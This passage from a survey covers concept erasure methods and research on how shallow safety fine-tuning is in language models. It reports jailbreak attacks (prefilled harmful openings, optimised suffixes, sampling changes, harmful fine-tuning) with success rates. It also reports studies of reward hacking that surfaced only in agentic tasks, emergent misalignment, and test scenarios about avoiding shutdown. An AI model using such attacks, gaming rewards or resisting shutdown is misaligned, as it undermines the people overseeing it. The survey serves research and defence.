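A likely reason is that the adversary's score measures one classifier at one moment, while training keeps changing the encoder to defeat that classifier. The attacker learns from vectors that no longer change. Attackers also beat chance on the encoder's training messages, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out that the encoder hid race only in messages it had memorised. They suspected that rare words were partly responsible, since the encoder sees them too seldom to learn to hide what they reveal. In line with this, the messages that nearly every attacker classified correctly contained significantly rarer words than the messages on which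 attackers disagreed.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried to strengthen the adversary. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. Larger adversaries sometimes increased the leak. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, the attacker scored 60.6% against an encoder trained with the standard adversary and 69.4% against one trained with a much larger adversary. No setting worked best in every case, and none reliably stopped the leak. They concluded that developers should check the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

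### Removing directions until linear classifiers fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included both Gonen and Goldberg, proposed a method that leaves the encoder alone and edits its finished vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender. Such a classifier's weights form a vector $\theta$, and its score depends only on how far an input extends along $\theta$, so projecting $\theta$ out makes the classifier useless. A new linear classifier can usually still beat chance, because several directions carry part of the information. The method therefore trains another classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats:

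$$P_{i+1}=P_i-P_i\,u_i u_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $P_i$ combines all the projections made so far, and $u_i$ is the latest classifier's weight vector, rescaled to length one. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, after the nullspace, the set of vectors to which a classifier gives a score of zero. Each round uses a new classifier, as Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest it should, but also deletes a dimension.

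Some of those deletions are unnecessary. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues described linear erasure as a game between a classifier $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may remove at most $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}Px_n\big)$$

The classifier is trained to reduce the loss $\ell$, which measures the error in predicting the label $y_n$ from the vector $x_n$, and the projection is trained to increase it. For ordinary classifiers, alternating between training the classifier and training the projection gives an approximate solution. Linear regression has an exact solution, which is to remove the single direction $X^{\top}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the vectors and $y$ lists their labels. When the data are centred, this direction points along the covariance between the vectors and the labels.

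The first step of iterative nullspace projection instead removes the direction of the regression's weight vector, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$. The weights correct for correlations among the coordinates, so they generally point in a different direction from the covariance. Removing their direction therefore leaves part of the covariance, and the method needs further rounds to remove the rest.

For an attribute with two values, the covariance points along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out this difference once and compared this with 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds gave better scores on the association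 test, but most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore doubted that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

### Equal means and the LEACE guarantee

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved exactly when linear erasure succeeds. A linear predictor has the form $\eta(X)=b+WX$, where $X$ is now a single random vector. They call a label $Z$ linearly guarded if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers is convex. The researchers proved that a label is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean vector.

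The proof that equal means are sufficient takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(X),Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid Z],Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],Z)\big]$$

Replacing every prediction in a group with the group's average cannot increase a convex loss. If the groups have the same mean vector, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for every group, so this replacement gives a constant prediction whose loss is no higher than the original predictor's. If the means differ, some linear predictor achieves a lower logarithmic loss than any constant prediction.

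Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear one that moves the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE subtracts some multiple of $\delta$ from every vector and uses the covariances to choose the multiple. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

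The four-word example shows what can remain after the means of two groups are made equal. The original vectors of *nurse* and *receptionist* have a mean of (−0.55, 0.75), and those of *captain* and *engineer* have a mean of (0.55, −0.75). Hard debiasing deleted the first coordinate, but the means still differed on the second, at 0.75 and −0.75. Projecting out the difference between the original means instead removes each vector's component along the diagonal line that joins them. Each word then has one number left, its position along the line perpendicular to that diagonal.

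| Word | Position after projecting out the mean difference |
|---|---|
| nurse | −0.01 |
| receptionist | 0.01 |
| captain | 0.07 |
| engineer | −0.07 |

Both groups now have a mean of zero. LEACE has exactly the same effect on these four words, because the difference between the means happens to be uncorrelated with the remaining coordinate. But magnitude alone still separates the groups, since the numbers for the words stereotyped as female are smaller than 0.04 in magnitude and the numbers for the other two words are larger.

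A linear classifier cannot use that rule, because it can only split the line at one point. But it can still do better than guessing. If it labels every word with a number above 0.04 as male, it classifies three of the four words correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the share of correct answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that minimises the logarithmic loss, would give all four words the same score.

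He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out a similar gap for another common measure, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, counting ties as half. The value expected by chance is 0.5. Suppose three words in one group score 1, 1 and −2, and every word in the other group scores 0. Both groups have a mean of zero, but a word from the first group outscores one from the second two times out of three, so the AUROC is 2/3.

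A logistic-regression probe fitted to the same data as LEACE must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, because LEACE makes the group means equal there. This result is not evidence about new data, where the means will match only approximately.

### Nonlinear erasure

A nonlinear probe can use the size rule from the four-word example. Squaring the four leftover numbers gives about 0.0001 for *nurse* and *receptionist* and about 0.005 for *captain* and *engineer*, so a linear classifier can separate the squares perfectly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to block such probes with kernels. A kernel is a similarity measure equal to the dot product of two vectors after each is expanded into a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its coordinates.

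Ravfogel and colleagues ran their erasure game in the expanded space, then trained a small neural network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. Their method could stop a classifier from predicting gender if it used the same kernel as the eraser, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the information. They concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure was still an open problem.

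Later methods hide gender much better from a standard neural-network probe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compared several of them on GloVe word vectors. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings for 196 word pairs.

| Method | Accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe | Word-similarity score |
|---|---|---|
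| None | 100.0% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, applied after linear erasure | 51.8% | 0.64 |

Chance is 50%. KRaM is a kernel-based method that trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender group. LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, extends the idea of equal means by searching for a projection that gives the two groups the same distribution. It measures the remaining mismatch as the distance between the groups' means in an expanded feature space. With the kernel they used, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The version in the table kept 125 of the 300 dimensions.

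A probe would probably do worse than these scores on ordinary words after LEACE, because the words tested came from the two ends of the gender direction and so were unusually easy to tell apart, as in Gonen and Goldberg's tests. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, chose 15,000 GloVe words in a similar way and found that k-means sorted them by gender perfectly.

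The low scores are not a clear success either. A probe would probably beat chance even on fair word vectors, so a method that lowers its accuracy to 50% may remove some ordinary meaning. That loss could explain part of the fall in word similarity.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) offers a guarantee against nonlinear probes. An encoder turns a vector $X$ into an erased vector $Z$, and a decoder reconstructs $X$ from $Z$ and the gender label $C$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between $Z$ and $C$. Because the decoder receives gender separately, $Z$ can omit it but must keep everything else needed to reconstruct $X$.

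The theory uses two quantities. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$. If $Z$ is computed from $X$ and is independent of $C$, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)=H(Z\mid C)\le H(X\mid C)$$

The two sides are equal if the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly. In that case $Z$ contains no information about gender, and no other gender-free encoding computed from $X$ could preserve more of the other information in $X$.

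This guarantee applies only if training achieves both perfect independence and perfect reconstruction, and nothing ensures that it will. Simai and colleagues also assume that everything worth preserving is independent of the erased concept. Stereotypes break this assumption almost by definition, because they link gender to things people want the vectors to represent, such as occupations. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure and preservation can't both be perfect when the concept is entangled with the information to be preserved, but they found in a simulation that small departures from independence did only small damage.

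The practical results are better than the idealised theory might suggest. Simai and colleagues tested their method on BERT's vectors for short biographies, erasing gender and then predicting each person's profession. Profession accuracy was about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%. Obliviator, which they describe as the previous best method, had a profession accuracy of about 61% at the same level of gender accuracy when it used profession labels during erasure, and about 56% when it didn't.

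### Erasure and usefulness

Saillenfest and Lemberger had already measured this trade-off on the same collection of biographies. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. LEACE barely changed either figure (98.6% and 79.8%). KRaM reduced gender accuracy to 56.4%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, but profession accuracy fell to 51.4%. LEOPARD did better, with 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. These results also suggest that Simai and colleagues' improvement over earlier methods may be smaller than their comparison with Obliviator implies.

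Better methods can reduce the cost of erasure, but He and colleagues proved that some conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the task are correlated. Their argument applies even to linear classifiers. Suppose a collection of biographies contains only nurses and surgeons, and an eraser has made gender linearly undetectable within each profession. Male and female nurses then share a mean vector $m_1$, and male and female surgeons share a mean vector $m_0$. If $\pi_f$ is the proportion of women who are nurses and $\pi_m$ the proportion of men, the difference between the overall means for women and men is

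$$(\pi_f-\pi_m)(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE requires this difference to be zero. If women are more likely than men to be nurses, it is zero only if $m_1=m_0$, and then the two professions are linearly guarded too. An eraser that equalises the overall means must therefore either make nurses and surgeons linearly indistinguishable or leave gender linearly detectable within at least one profession.

He and colleagues found such leakage in medical images. They considered a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, the vectors still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. The erasure could still look successful, because an attacker who had only the vectors was worse at predicting chest tubes than someone who knew only the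 diagnosis. In a separate test on celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes, the leakage persisted after LEACE in all four image models.

Their alternative equalises the means within each diagnosis. Linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about the same. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can still guess from it who is likely to have a tube, so this approach suits cases where people are entitled to know the task label.

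Some of the damage that erasing a concept does to a model can be avoided by choosing a better method. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, fitting the eraser to one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations in later layers. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which also stops linear classifiers from detecting the concept but ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Someone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

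### When debiasing makes a bias easier to detect

Some debiasing methods change a model's predictions without trying to erase anything from its activations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what these methods do inside the model. The biases in their experiments were shortcuts in datasets, not social stereotypes. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, the answer is often yes when the first sentence contains every word of the second, so a model can learn to check for overlapping words instead of comparing meanings.

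The debiasing methods first train a weak model that picks up the shortcut. They then train the main model to rely less on examples that the weak model already gets right. One version uses the loss

$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct answer. A higher $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the easy examples further.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to detect word overlap from the main model's activations. They scored it by compression, which measures how much the activations shorten a coded list of the correct labels. A higher score means the probe can extract the information more easily. The table shows results for BERT on the MNLI dataset. The debiased model was trained with the loss above and had the best accuracy on sentence pairs written to defeat the shortcut.

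| Model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on pairs that defeat the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with debiasing | 4.8 | 75.3% |

The debiased model relied less on the shortcut, but it was easier to tell from its activations when the shortcut applied. Raising $\gamma$ also made the shortcut easier to detect. Improved robustness correlated positively with ease of detection in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words in MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so the experiment with $\gamma$ is better evidence that stronger debiasing causes the effect.

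This may not be a defect, since a model might need to detect overlapping words to avoid relying on them. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. Citing Gonen and Goldberg, they suggest that the finding could be alarming if it extended to social bias, but they did not test that. Their experiments do show that a model's outputs can improve while the bias becomes easier to read from its activations, so better outputs are not evidence that the bias has been erased.

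### Testing with a classifier the fix was not trained against

Elazar and Goldberg's experiment suggests that an erasure should be tested with a probe that played no part in producing it. Training the same kind of probe again was enough to expose the leak in adversarial training. LEACE and kernel erasure can defeat every classifier of the kind they target, so testing them requires a different kind of probe, such as a neural network after linear erasure or a different kernel after kernel erasure. When the concept is correlated with a task, the test should also be run within each task group, as He and colleagues did with diagnoses.

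Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

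The retrained classifier learned only to predict professions, without gender labels, but it again treated men and women differently. LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because LEACE equalises the average vectors for men and women overall, while the gap is measured within each profession. Users of published erased vectors are likely to train their own classifiers on them, so the figure after retraining is more realistic.

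No set of probes can establish that a concept is gone. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting vectors against every nonlinear classifier without damaging them is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. They point out that, in the worst case, vectors could contain a concept in encrypted form, so that every practical probe would fail but anyone with the key could still recover the information.

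## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Concept erasure edits a model's vectors directly. Developers of chat models usually train them on examples of good and bad replies instead, without controlling what changes inside the model. Since 2023, researchers comparing models before and after this training have mostly found that the replies changed far more than the abilities behind them, but they disagree about the mechanism and how widely the finding applies.

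### Preference training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Preference training adjusts these probabilities using comparisons between replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_+$ and a rejected reply $y_-$, it minimises

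$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_+)}{\rho(y_-)}\right),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, so $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the rejected reply becomes less likely.

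The loss in preference training depends only on the probabilities of replies, so a model that can no longer write the rejected reply can have the same loss as one that still can but rarely starts to. Preference training also commonly penalises the model for moving far from the original model, which favours whichever solution changes less.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that makes it behave as people want, mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, with no preference training. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the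 fine-tuned model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

A thousand examples contain very little of what the model needed to know, so most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious. In testing, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

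Under this hypothesis, a deeper change would be an ability that appears only after extensive fine-tuning. Critics have pointed to many tasks on which performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute on vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They measure instead how much information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task:

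$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. Under the hypothesis, pretraining makes this program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough to perform strongly on some tasks.

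They also found that reaching the best performance from a pretrained model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and that further training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. The later training therefore made existing abilities much easier to use. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, but the same measure could also be used to test safety fixes. A fix would count as removing a dangerous ability if restoring that ability took as long a program as it would with a never-trained baseline.

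### A thin layer over existing abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues examined the internals of small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often letters such as *a* and *b* occurred in a string, with very little training on *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count only *b*, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could often answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

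After fine-tuning on strings with this pattern, the model counted *b* well only where the shortcut worked. With a low learning rate, meaning small training steps, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that fine-tuning makes to an existing ability. A higher learning rate sometimes altered the original ability more.

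They also tested relearning in models that write simple stories. They used three methods to fine-tune models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The baseline had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist after different amounts of retraining, where the original fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | No retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
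|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained baseline | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |

The model fine-tuned with randomisation gives the fairest comparison, because it started level with the baseline, as if it had never learned about twists. It then relearned them faster than the baseline learned them. If fine-tuning had changed the model more deeply, it would have relearned them no faster. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. Stronger evidence comes from the training loss, which fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level that the baselines never reached.

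### Toxic components that remain after training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked what DPO does to a model that writes toxic text. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. In each of its layers, a block of 4,096 neurons adds the following to the activation $x$:

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to that response. The function $f$ keeps the response close to zero when the dot product of $k_i$ and $x$ is negative. Adding a value vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

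Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then found the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe, many of which made insults and obscenities more likely. For DPO, they created 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, in which the preferred continuation was ordinary and the rejected one was deliberately toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

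DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations, so the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. To confirm this, they made the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons ten times as long. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

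A deeper change would have altered the toxic value vectors so that activating their neurons more strongly no longer produced toxic text. Lee and colleagues suggested eliminating the regions of activation space that trigger toxic neurons, or updating only the weights responsible. They suspected that the penalty for moving away from the original model encourages many small changes instead.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that this explanation was incomplete. They took four models that had not yet had DPO and set the responses of the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average values after DPO. If weaker responses from these neurons were the main cause of DPO's reduction in toxicity, this change should have produced most of that reduction. It produced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B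 and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the activations less towards toxicity, and the others pushed them more. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced this push, toxicity fell about as much as it did with DPO, or more. They treat toxicity as a single direction, but acknowledge that different kinds, such as insults and hate speech, might lie along different directions.

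The correction also limits what Lee and colleagues' reversal experiment proves. Lengthening the key vectors tenfold showed that the toxic neurons still worked, but it could have restored toxicity no matter how DPO had reduced it. The experiment still shows that the ability to produce toxic text survived, but the claim that DPO works mainly by avoiding those neurons no longer holds. Yang and colleagues also concluded that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and they infer that small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them.

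### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models token by token with the pretrained models they were built from. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. This fell to 2.1%, without any safety training, when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

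Safety training could therefore succeed by changing only the opening words. Qi and colleagues measured how much the chat and pretrained models disagreed about each successive token of a harmful reply, and found by far the largest differences at the first few tokens. For a harmful reply $h$ with first token $h_1$,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If the first factor is zero, the whole reply has zero probability, even if the model would certainly continue it once it had begun. Ordinary training does little to teach the model to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this into a theory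 that safety training shifts the opening and relies on the pretrained model's tendency to continue as it began.

Qi and colleagues defined a deeper change as the ability to recover after a harmful start, and tried to produce it. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, paired with replies that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded.

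| Attack | Original chat model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changing how the model samples tokens (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

This is a substantial improvement, but "depth" here means how far into the reply the model is. A model that returns to refusing at the fortieth token may still have all the knowledge it needed to continue, and the improved model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Under the definitions used for debiasing, the improvement counts as more effective suppression rather than removal.

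Six fine-tuning updates on 100 harmful examples raised the original chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again at the first tokens. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples led to a rate of 88.9%, while a version that strongly restricted changes at the first five tokens kept it to 4.6%. This supports the claim that the opening tokens matter causally. The restriction works as a defence only where a company controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

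Later work suggests that preference training need not be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of DPO that presents training examples in planned stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply.

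### How much of alignment is superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure directly how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last step is a linear layer that converts its final activation into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept the rest of a pretrained model fixed and trained only an adjustment to this layer, so that the model imitated the token probabilities of its chat version. They count whatever the adjustment can reproduce as superficial, because the adjustment can change which words the model selects but not how earlier layers process the text.

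The table shows the results for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Lower scores are better in the first two rows and higher scores in the last two.

| Test | Pretrained | Pretrained, adjusted last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness score | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |
| Truthful answers | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

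The adjusted layer reproduced all of the measured improvement in safety and toxicity. On average, it reproduced 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one example, it gave the model the chat version's step-by-step format, but the model added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. The adjusted model's probabilities matched the chat model's almost exactly for about the first ten tokens and less closely after that, which fits Qi and colleagues' findings.

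These results contradict the strong claim that alignment is only style, but they don't show how the chat model produces safe replies. They show that changing the last layer is enough to pass these safety tests. The chat model may have changed in deeper ways, but the tests couldn't detect this because both models got perfect scores. Harder tests, such as supplying the start of a harmful reply, might reveal a difference between them.

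Style training alone doesn't guarantee safety either. When Chen and colleagues applied the LIMA approach to the same pretrained model, its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) fairly concludes that the evidence as a whole is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but does not establish that later training affects only style or leaves a model's core reasoning unchanged.

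### Drifting back towards pretraining

If safety training changes little, further training might easily reverse it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, and called this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A small amount of new data then worsens the model's fit to each older dataset $D_i$ in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

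$$|D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i})\approx\text{constant}$$

The second factor is the change in the gap between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining data is a thousand times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. But the theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. The theorem also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

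Researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe replies started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If safety training had changed the models more deeply, more of it would have made them harder to corrupt. The second stage trained the models directly on unsafe replies, so it tested how easily someone can undo safety training, not whether models drift back by themselves.

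Safety training is easy to reverse on purpose, but harmless fine-tuning doesn't always reverse it. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, but the same training raised Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Plaut in which safety training persisted when developers later trained language-model agents to be more helpful.

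### Safe in chat, unsafe elsewhere

A model may also behave well only in situations that resemble its safety training. Anthropic reported this in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Testing it only in conversation would have missed this misbehaviour. A deeper change would have made the model behave well in agentic tasks too, even though the safety training did not cover them.

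*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related effect in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found that such training can make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to code. Presenting the insecure code as teaching material seemed to prevent this, since GPT-4.1 models trained that way gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But they gave misaligned answers to some of those questions more often when the questions had a classroom framing like that of the training data. GPT-4o models showed no comparable increase.

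In these cases, unlike in the toxicity experiments, a change of setting brought the behaviour back without anyone altering the model's weights.

### Changing what a model learns in pretraining

If later training mostly adjusts what a model learned in pretraining, developers could try changing the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

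The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
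| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and it extended to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect, and only in scenarios that the documents covered. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which included many safety examples. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage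 points.

This is good evidence that pretraining can have effects that ordinary safety training doesn't override. It is weaker evidence of safe behaviour, because choosing between two described actions is much easier than acting well in a long task. The later training was also meant to make the models safer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference would survive an attempt to reverse it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which also tries to build safety into pretraining, still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

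## Refusal as a direction in a model's activations

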